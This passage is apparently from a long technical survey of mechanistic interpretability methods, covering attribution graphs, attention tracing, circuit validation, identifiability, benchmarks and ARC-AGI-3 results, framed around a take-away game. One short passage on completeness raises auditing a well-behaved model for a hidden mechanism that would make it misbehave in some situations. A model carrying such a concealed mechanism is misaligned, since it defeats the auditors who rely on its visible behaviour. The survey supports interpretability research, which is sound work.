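A player also needs to choose a target, such as leaving 4 counters, and work back to the move that reaches it. But finding a rhyme doesn't require the model to work out what an opponent would do. Writing the poem also takes many forward passes, and each one can use the plan that an earlier pass stored at the line break.

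The group estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Each graph covers only one predicted token, so tracing a model's written reasoning would take many graphs.

### Why arithmetic takes an extra step

The graphs of addition are more directly relevant to number games. To answer 36+59, Haiku used several paths in parallel. Some features estimated the sum as roughly 92, while others computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

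The features for pairs of digits work like entries in an addition table. A model needs some step of this kind because a feature that responds only when the sum is 5 can't be computed in one step from separate features for the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because these two pairs contain the same four numbers and so have the same combined input.

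The same argument applies to subtraction. Taking 1 from 5 counters and taking 2 from 6 both leave 4. If a feature responded to both and received separate contributions from the pile and the move, it would also respond to taking 2 from 5 or 1 from 6. A model that compares moves by what they leave therefore needs an intermediate step, which might appear in a graph as features for particular combinations of pile and move.

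### What fixed attention hides

An edge between two token positions has to pass through an attention head. In the worked example, the weight of 0.5 from "Texas" to *Austin* might be an attention weight of 0.8 multiplied by 0.625 for the rest of the path. The method takes the 0.8 as given from the original run, so the graph shows what information the head carried but not why the head attended to "Texas".

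Attribution graphs work badly for induction. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentioned Aunt Sally once and ended with the word "Aunt". The graph showed "Sally" features at the earlier name promoting *Sally* as the next word. It didn't show that the model attended to that name because "Aunt" came before it, which is the defining behavior of an induction head. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed the letter B going from the list of options to the answer, but not how the model identified B as correct. The researchers describe such graphs as essentially useless.

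When a model learns a task from the prompt, the rule may lie in how the model chooses where to attend. With the ABA and ABB triples, an ordinary attribution graph would show which token the retrieval heads copied, but not how the model chose it. Gao and Gao's readers pose the same problem because they find the right label by matching keys.

Some evidence of a rule may still appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete "the opposite of small" in English, French and Chinese, and found features for the operation "antonym" that worked in all three. They liken these features to function vectors. Replacing them with "synonym" features made the model give a synonym, although this took six times the normal activation. But the antonym features seemed to have one crucial effect on where heads attended, so the connection between "antonym" and "large" was missing from the graph. A researcher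 might find features for the rule of a game without finding how they affect the move.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

A later method fills part of this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's attention score, before it becomes an attention weight, depends on the product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

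score = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> + bias and error terms

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of a feature at the attending position, and *b*<sub>j</sub> is the activation of a feature at the position it might attend to. The head's weights determine *w*<sub>ij</sub>, the strength of the match between the two features. If *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *w* = 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

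To find which heads to examine, the group also calculated how much of each edge passes through each head, which they call the head loading. A huge number of chains of heads can connect two features several layers apart, so the group trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to make each edge cover only one layer. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may describe little beyond the prompt being studied.

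On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method recovered both halves of the induction mechanism. Some heads attended from "Sally" back to the "Aunt" before it and recorded that "Sally" was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the group removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating *Sally* and suggested common names for aunts. The group had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, partly because other heads took over when the first ones stopped attending. When the group held the attention of the other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

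The antonym result is more encouraging for research on rules. In the French version of the prompt, features for "opposite" entered the queries of the heads that turned "small" into "large". Suppressing those features in the queries made Haiku repeat the French word for "small" or give synonyms of it. The method thus showed that an operation named in the prompt affected the answer by changing where the heads attended. A rule that the model infers from examples might work the same way, but none of these cases tests that.

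Kamath's group also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it didn't. The group had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear sign of this. The same heads helped check whether 18+5=23, again without clear evidence that the model first calculated the sum. Asking a model whether a move is legal may therefore reveal a different circuit from the one it uses to choose a move.

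Several things remain unexplained:

- Because positions compete for attention, a token's own score doesn't determine how much it gets. A researcher still has to look by hand for features that lower the scores of competing tokens.
- Some models add information about token positions inside the attention calculation, where features of the residual stream don't capture it.
- Error terms can block the trace. In the multiple-choice example, the heads looked for "correct answer" features, but the group could not work out in detail how the model had computed those features.

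*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a simpler way to divide a head's queries and keys into readable parts and measure how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained. One of its test cases is binding, the way a model keeps track of which items in a prompt belong together. A model would need something similar to keep track of which piece is on which square.

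### Open tools and replications

Researchers outside Anthropic can do much of this work with free software. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) lists several tools. The Circuit-Tracer library, released by Hanna and colleagues in 2025, computes and prunes graphs and runs interventions. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features and graphs, and the research group EleutherAI has released code for training cross-layer transcoders.

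Several groups used such methods in 2025. One project reproduced cross-layer transcoders and compared them systematically with per-layer transcoders. Merullo and colleagues replicated an earlier finding about how a model picks a number greater than another number in the prompt, and Harrasse and colleagues studied how models handle several languages. However, Draye and colleagues describe applications of cross-layer transcoders as limited, partly because training them takes a lot of compute.

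CLT-Forge is a library that combines training, automatic descriptions of features, graphs and interventions. Its developers used it to train a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers. This took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, or 136 processor-hours. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take 210 processor-hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version, for transcoders with more features and more training text.

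The resources required are therefore manageable for small models, but these models may not be able to play the game. CLT-Forge keeps attention patterns fixed, so its graphs, like the original ones, don't show how the model computes those patterns.

### Tracing through neurons

Researchers may not need transcoders to trace a circuit. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces influence through ordinary MLP neurons, building on an earlier finding that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. This removes the need to train a transcoder and the risk that the transcoder computes the answer differently from the model. The neurons still have to be interpreted, and *ADAG* automates that step.

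For each neuron, the method calculates how much each token in the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that have similar numbers on both measures. A language model writes several descriptions of each group, and another model predicts the numbers from each description. The method keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions.

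For groups of neurons that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt, the automatic descriptions predicted which tokens activated a group about as well as an expert's descriptions did (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and they predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison is biased towards the automatic method because that method used the best of 20 attempts.

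The full procedure recovered the two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model normally gave *Austin* a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 per cent and raised *Oklahoma* to 22.1 per cent. *Austin* was still the most likely answer, so other neurons must have carried some of the information. ADAG also blocks influence through queries and keys, so it can't show why a head attended to a particular token.

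### Tracing back from a probe

A trace can start from the score of a linear probe instead of a token, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). The score is the dot product of the probe's direction with the residual stream. The resulting graph shows which features made a property readable, even if the model's output never mentions it. For the take-away game, a researcher could start from a probe for "taking 3 wins" and see which features led to that evaluation.

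The group compared these graphs with ordinary ones on the same prompts. For a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the predicted tokens. Ablating the features found only in the token's graph changed every predicted token but lowered the score only to 101.8.

Palit's group conclude that the mechanisms that represent a concept differ from those that produce the output. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed 25 per cent of the tokens in Gemma and had almost no effect on the score in Llama-3.2-1B. Still, the toxicity result suggests that if we trace a readable evaluation of a move back to its source, we might find features that play no part in choosing the move.

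### Games seen as pixels

Bricken's answer to Patel mentioned a circuit that turns pixels into objects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended tracing to Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts images as well as text. A separate vision encoder converts each image into 256 tokens, which enter the language model along with the words. The group trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, using text, captioned images and questions about images.

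Image tokens don't correspond to words, so features that respond to them are hard to name. The researchers used heat maps of the vision encoder's attention to estimate which part of the picture each token represented. They report that features combining appearance with meaning appear only in higher layers, and they also report circuits for math problems shown as images.

This is relevant to a game on a screen, but most of Bricken's first circuit could be missing from the graph, because the trace begins with the tokens that the vision encoder produces, and the encoder may already have identified objects. The group also ran their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. A successful intervention therefore shows how the replacement model works, and the original model would need to be tested separately.

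### Comparing the graphs for "wins" and "loses"

In the take-away game with 6 counters and moves of 1, 2 or 3, the right move is 2 if taking the last counter wins and 1 if it loses. A researcher could make one graph for the "wins" prompt and another for the "loses" prompt, tracing each back from the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1". Features for the pile size and the permitted moves should appear in both graphs. Features active in only one would be candidates for representing the rule or its effect on the evaluation of moves. She should also measure their activations in the other run, since a graph normally leaves out inactive features. If the graphs had much the same features but different edges between token positions, she would look for the heads responsible and attribute their attention scores to pairs of features. Large error terms at "wins" or "loses" would mean that the transcoder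 had missed much of how the model processed the word. To test any candidate features she found, she could replace those from the "wins" prompt with those from the "loses" prompt and see whether the answer changed from 2 to 1. She would have to let the attention patterns change, because keeping them fixed would hide any effect the rule has on attention.

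## Testing whether a proposed circuit is right

Patching, probing and circuit tracing all lead to a hypothesis that certain components, connected in a certain way, produce the model's answer. The experiments that suggested the hypothesis can't confirm it, because a researcher who searches thousands of components will find some with large effects by chance. It needs further tests, each of which rules out a different mistake.

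| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model | The model does just as well without these components |
| Sufficiency | Keeps the circuit and ablates the rest | The circuit lacks an essential part |
| Completeness | Removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and compares the damage | The circuit lacks components that share or back up its work |
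| Minimality | Removes each component of the circuit in turn | Some components contribute nothing |
| Random controls | Ablates random components from the same layers | Any damage to those layers has the same effect |
| Fresh prompts | Repeats the tests on prompts she didn't use in the search | The circuit fits only the original prompts |
| Prediction | States in advance what will happen in a new kind of case | She adjusted the explanation to fit the results |

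Necessity and sufficiency are weak tests on their own, because a component that the model needs for all text is necessary for every task, and the whole model is sufficient for any task it can do. Completeness is the test people skip most often. If removing a head ruins the circuit but hardly affects the whole model, the model must have another way to do what that head does, and the circuit is missing it.

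The usual test of minimality can also mislead. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a circuit counts as minimal if patching any one of its components lowers performance by at least a set amount. But *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a toy circuit of three components that passes this kind of test even though it is larger than necessary. Removing any one component makes the circuit fail, but it still works when two particular components are removed together. This can happen when two components cancel each other out, so that a circuit works with both or with neither.

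To be sure that no smaller circuit works, a researcher has to test every subset, which takes 4,096 runs for 12 components and more than a billion for 30. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset for groups of 12 neurons. The work follows a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced the same change in three smaller models by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character. In these models, 4, 7 and 8 of the 12 neurons were enough. Of 28 such questions where the full group changed the answer, 17 had two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed it. Calling the 12 neurons "the circuit" would therefore be wrong, even though random neurons never had this effect.

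A random control can be a whole network with random weights, as well as a set of random components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper reports a similar false positive in a language model with random weights: a probe on the model's activations predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. If a circuit search works about as well on a random network as on the trained one, its result on the trained network is not evidence of anything the model learned.

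Testing on fresh prompts matters because, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Average scores can also hide failures. A circuit that scores 150 per cent on half the prompts and zero on the other half averages 75 per cent, although it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on any of them.

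### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually summarise the test of sufficiency in a single number. Rai and colleagues calculate it as

faithfulness = (circuit margin − baseline margin) / (full margin − baseline margin)

The full margin comes from the intact model, the circuit margin from a run with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the baseline margin from a run with everything ablated, including the circuit. If the full margin is 4, the circuit margin is 3 and the baseline margin is 0, the score is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0), or 75 per cent.

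The score depends on the kind of ablation. Setting every output to zero might make the two answers equally likely, for a baseline of 0. Replacing the outputs with those from the other prompt of a contrast pair makes the rival answer more likely, so the baseline might be −4. The same circuit margin of 3 would then give (3 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 87.5 per cent. In practice the circuit margin would change too, because the rest of the model would send different input to the circuit's components.

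A change of method can reverse the conclusion. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The effect also held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular country or capital. Replacing the activations with those from similar prompts revealed this, which the random control could not do.

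The ablation method also affects which circuit a search finds. ACDC, an automated method, starts with all the connections between components and removes those that hardly affect the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran it on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 with two kinds of ablation and the same threshold. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave circuits with 353 connections on average and 91 per cent accuracy, while replacing them with zeros gave circuits with 2,195 connections on average and 88 per cent accuracy.

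### Self-repair

When other components compensate for an ablated one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, researchers call it self-repair or the hydra effect.

Later heads can compensate for an ablated head without any mechanism for detecting the damage. They compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so removing one head's output changes what they attend to and copy. Suppose head A adds 2 to the margin, and a later head B adds nothing when A's output is present but 1.5 when it is missing. Ablating A then lowers the margin by only 0.5, a quarter of what A normally contributes. In the Aunt Sally experiment by Kamath's group, this kind of compensation more than doubled the number of heads they had to change.

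A small effect from a single ablation doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of three connections from GPT-2, accuracy on the indirect-object task stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. A researcher who tested them only one at a time would have dismissed all three. The result doesn't show whether other parts of the model changed what they did in response to the removal or were already doing the same job. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could repeat the single ablations with the later components fixed at their normal outputs.

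### Several circuits for one task

Three studies from 2026 challenge, in different ways, the assumption that a task has only one circuit. People make this assumption when they write about "the circuit" for a task.

Chen and colleagues found one circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched for another as different as possible by penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either. Both chose the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero. Over 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Eight other tasks and subtasks also had pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap.

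The results from Chen's group don't fully support their conclusion that the model contains several competing mechanisms, all active in normal use. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 93 per cent of the second one in place, but accuracy still falls to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Their scoring was also lenient, since a circuit only had to rank *Mary* above *John*. When they used another search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the least similar pair shared 34 per cent of their connections, compared with 6 per cent when circuits only had to do the task.

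A circuit can perform well in isolation without solving the task the way the intact model does. The smallest one they found has only the three connections described above and is 86.7 per cent accurate. The connections run from the input through the first MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so its attention can't depend on the names. In Wang's original account, this head lowers the logits of names it attends to. The three-connection circuit probably lowers the logits of both names, and lowers *John*'s more because *John* occurs twice. This would usually give the right answer without any of the steps by which, according to Wang's group, the intact model finds the repeated name and steers attention away from it.

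*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. The task was pure copying. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

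Each of the 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and ablating any one of them reduced accuracy to nearly zero. But in the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Still, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own.

The group then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, while random connections raised it by 1 point. The supposedly specialised connections were therefore almost as useful for the other bands as for their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits. When the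 group swapped activations between bands, the model produced the word from the other prompt at least 94 per cent of the time.

These tests are convincing only if they can detect a real difference. To check this, Makou's group trained small transformers in which one cue meant "copy the word that followed this one earlier" and another meant "ignore the prompt and give the memorised answer". Ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. A study of a game could use the same kind of check, since it also has to tell apart a rule learned from the prompt and an answer recalled from training.

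The group also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, rather than only the connections the search selected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

Rai and colleagues' comparison of task variants also gives evidence on whether all the prompts for one task use the same mechanism. In 43 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. For example, in a task that asked which object was in which box, a circuit for the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

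They also sorted prompts into groups by which connections contributed to each answer, without using the variant labels. In all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, the groups largely matched the variants. But the circuits for these groups divided clearly between the variants in only 4 of the 7, and random groups also showed a division in 2. The method seems useful for suggesting where mechanisms differ, but not for proving that they do.

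The three studies are compatible because they vary different things. Makou's group found different subsets of connections that implement one mechanism. Chen's group found different subsets that can produce the same choice, but didn't show that the intact model uses a different procedure for each. Rai's 7 pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms, and those mechanisms apply to different prompts. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other.

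A researcher who finds two different circuits for the same game should first test each one on the prompts used to find the other. She should also repeat the search several times and give more weight to connections that recur. A description of roles, such as "these heads carry the permitted moves", is likely to be more stable than a list of connections.

### Whether experiments can identify one circuit

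Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

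Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do a vast number of tasks, so these counts may not apply to them, but Méloux's group point out that nobody has shown why the problem would disappear in larger models. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

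*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. The data may be too limited, in which case a researcher can rule some explanations out by restricting the kinds she will accept. Or the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behavior. More prompts of the same kind won't resolve that case, so she needs more targeted interventions, such as changing one pathway while holding another fixed.

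He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when a finite number of interventions can settle a claim about a mechanism. They define a distance *D*, which measures how much information one trial gives, on average, to distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If *D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs an average of at least

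log(1/*α*) / *D*

trials, where *α* is the accepted risk of confirming a false one. With *α* = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01, this is about 3.0 / 0.01, or 300 trials. For a claim that some small set of heads exceeds a success threshold, *D* shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set and the threshold. Halving the gap therefore makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish.

The group also tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting weights. They copied the outputs of sets of heads from one indirect-object prompt into another and measured how often the answer changed to match. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach the threshold, while exactly one pair was enough in each of the other five.

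The unique pair that He's group found is compatible with the many circuits that Chen's group found, because the two groups used different tests. In the first test, He's group left the rest of the model running and looked for heads that can redirect its answer. Chen's group looked for connections that can produce the answer alone, with everything else removed. A small set of heads can control the choice of name even if many sets of connections can produce it. Whether a circuit is unique depends on the question, the unit of analysis and the intervention, so a researcher has to state all three.

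### The state of the benchmarks

Researchers use circuit discovery benchmarks to compare search methods on the same models and tasks. The best known is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Circuits score higher on it when they preserve a model's performance with few components, and its tasks include identifying indirect objects and doing addition. According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the results, a version of EAP-IG, which averages gradients as Kisako's group did, has the best average score. Other gradient methods are competitive.

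That ranking may not hold on other tasks. In the copying study, Makou's group compared EAP-IG with ACDC on circuits of the same size. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

Another approach is to compare a method's output with a known circuit. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with InterpBench, using 16 synthetic cases and the indirect-object task. Their method fits a sparse linear regression to recorded activations. It matched the accuracy of gradient methods with a fraction of the computation.

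Chen's group object that both kinds of benchmark assume a single correct circuit, either the known one or the smallest. This objection is weaker for a network built to contain a particular circuit, because the correct answer is known, than for MIB, where a small circuit with a high score may still be a shortcut like the three-connection one. Tasks such as addition and identifying indirect objects also rely on procedures already in the weights, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a method could find the components that learn a rule from the prompt.

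### How complete an explanation has to be

Some researchers expect a model's behaviour to break down into circuits that people can understand, and they aim to find the algorithm the model really uses. One reason to expect this, as Méloux and colleagues explain, is that networks often keep working after researchers prune many of their connections, which suggests that a small part of the network produces most of its behaviour. Another is that reading the board state from Othello-GPT seemed to require a complicated probe until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg described the discs as "mine" and "yours". Other parts of a model may look complicated only because nobody has found the right way to describe them.

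Completeness can also matter for safety. An auditor may want to know whether a model that behaves well has a hidden mechanism that would make it behave badly in some situations. An explanation of 90 per cent of its behaviour wouldn't settle this, because the mechanism could be in the other 10 per cent.

In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering models. He doubted that researchers could understand a model completely and reliably, because explanations still contained errors and left out many small effects. Partial understanding was often still useful, and simple tools such as probes sometimes worked better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. He therefore favoured judging interpretability by whether it helps solve a concrete problem, and using it as one safeguard among several.

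*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a similar position. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. It argues that researchers should judge an explanation by how well they can use it to answer a stated set of questions, such as what would happen if they changed a certain activation. On this view, two different circuits can both be good explanations if researchers can use either one to answer the questions accurately.

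This standard's weakness is that an intervention can work for the wrong reason. Méloux's group describe a dispute over interventions that may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Critics argued that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism, but defenders replied that it still allowed them to predict and control the model.

Both can be right, because they have different goals. Someone who only wants to control the model's moves in a game may not care which pathway she uses. Patel wanted to know what happens inside a model when it learns the game, and he couldn't find that out from a dormant pathway. But he didn't need to explain every component. A partial circuit could be enough if it handled new rules correctly and the model used it in normal play.

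### Five tests for the take-away game

Suppose a researcher has a candidate circuit for the game in which taking the last counter wins, and she thinks one part of it carries information about which moves are permitted. The predictions below assume that the whole model already plays these positions correctly. The third uses two prompts with the same right answer, so that copying the rule from one to the other would change the model's output, but copying the answer would not. The last uses a set of moves she left out of her search for the circuit. With 5 counters and moves of 1, 2 or 4, the right move is 2, because it leaves 3 and the opponent can't take all 3 in one turn. If the first prediction fails, she should repeat the test with the outputs of later heads outside the circuit held fixed, in case self-repair has hidden the effect.

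| Prediction | Intervention | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the circuit to apply the rule | With 5 counters and moves of 1, 3 or 4, replace the circuit's outputs with those from the prompt with moves of 1, 2 or 3 | The answer stays 3, or replacing random heads from the same layers also changes it to 1 |
| The circuit is enough to apply the rule | On the same prompt, keep the circuit and replace all other outputs instead | The answer changes from 3 to 1 |
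| One part carries the rule and not the answer | With 15 counters and moves of 1, 2 or 3, copy in that part's outputs from the prompt with 5 counters and moves of 1, 3 or 4 | The answer stays 3 instead of changing to 1 |
| Copying the rule doesn't simply disrupt the model | Copy the same outputs into a prompt with 19 counters and moves of 1, 2 or 3 | The answer is no longer 3 |
| The circuit works for a new rule | With 5 counters and moves of 1, 2 or 4, keep the circuit and replace all other outputs with those from the prompt with moves of 1, 2 or 3 | The answer is no longer 2 |

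## Learning a game over many steps of written reasoning

Most circuits researchers have located produce a single token. When a current model plays an unfamiliar game, it works over many tokens. It makes a move, reads what changed, writes out a guess at the rules and moves again. Each token takes its own forward pass, and everything the model has written becomes part of its input. A circuit within one forward pass may therefore explain only part of how the model learns the game.

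### Games that come without instructions

The closest existing test to the situation Patel described is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the player gets no instructions and is never told the objective, so it has to explore, work out how the game responds and guess what counts as winning. Later levels of each game add to the mechanics of earlier ones. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public.

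The score compares the player's number of actions with that of people who were also new to the game. According to *Schema* (2026), a player who finishes a level in *a* actions, when the human baseline is *h*, earns

credit = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has three levels, and a model matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3), or 25 per cent. Written reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can write thousands of tokens between moves without lowering its score.

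In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper reported a best score of 0.50 per cent after rescoring, by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the July record, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results.

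| Month (2026) | Model | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Probably public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
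| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The Standard score of 62.7 per cent is fairer for comparing models, and it appears to still be the highest on that harness as of early October.

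GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling, which fits the 13.3 per cent on public games. The fivefold gain in The Decoder's comparison is probably partly due to comparing different games.

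It is less clear how much the model has to write before each move. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none. A model with a good record of the game so far may be able to choose most moves with little writing, in which case more of the computation would happen within single forward passes. The model may also do some of its reasoning in other text, such as its condensed record of earlier moves.

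The distinction between recognising a task and learning one matters here too. When Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, the model stated the hidden rules of one game, which used common mechanics, before making its first move. Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

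### What outsiders can inspect

Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the weights of Astra or Opus 5, so they can't patch or trace them. *VISTA* (2026), an October paper on ARC-AGI-3, uses two closed-weight models that it describes as common in earlier work. Outsiders can still study what such models write and do. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays, along with the models' reasoning, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They looked for where a model formed a hypothesis, dropped a correct one or held on to a wrong one. In one common failure, a model correctly learned the local effect of an action but built a wrong theory of the game around it.

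Text like this can suggest what to look for in a model whose weights are available. GPT-OSS-120B is one candidate, and ARC Prize (2026) supplies a template for it in the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Simpler games would also help. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five games that follow the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. The conversion lost some of the spatial logic, but a researcher could use these games to study how a model learns the rules without first having to explain how it finds objects in a grid.

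### How a result gets from one token to the next

A model can use its earlier work by attending to activations at earlier positions and by reading the tokens it has written. Activations only pass information upward through the layers. A head in layer 10 reads the residual stream at an earlier position as it was on reaching layer 10, so it can't use a result the model computed there in layer 30. If the model writes the result down, the token enters at the bottom of the network and every layer can use it. Writing out steps therefore lets the model get past the limit that depth sets on a single forward pass.

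The second route carries much less information. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position contains thousands of numbers.

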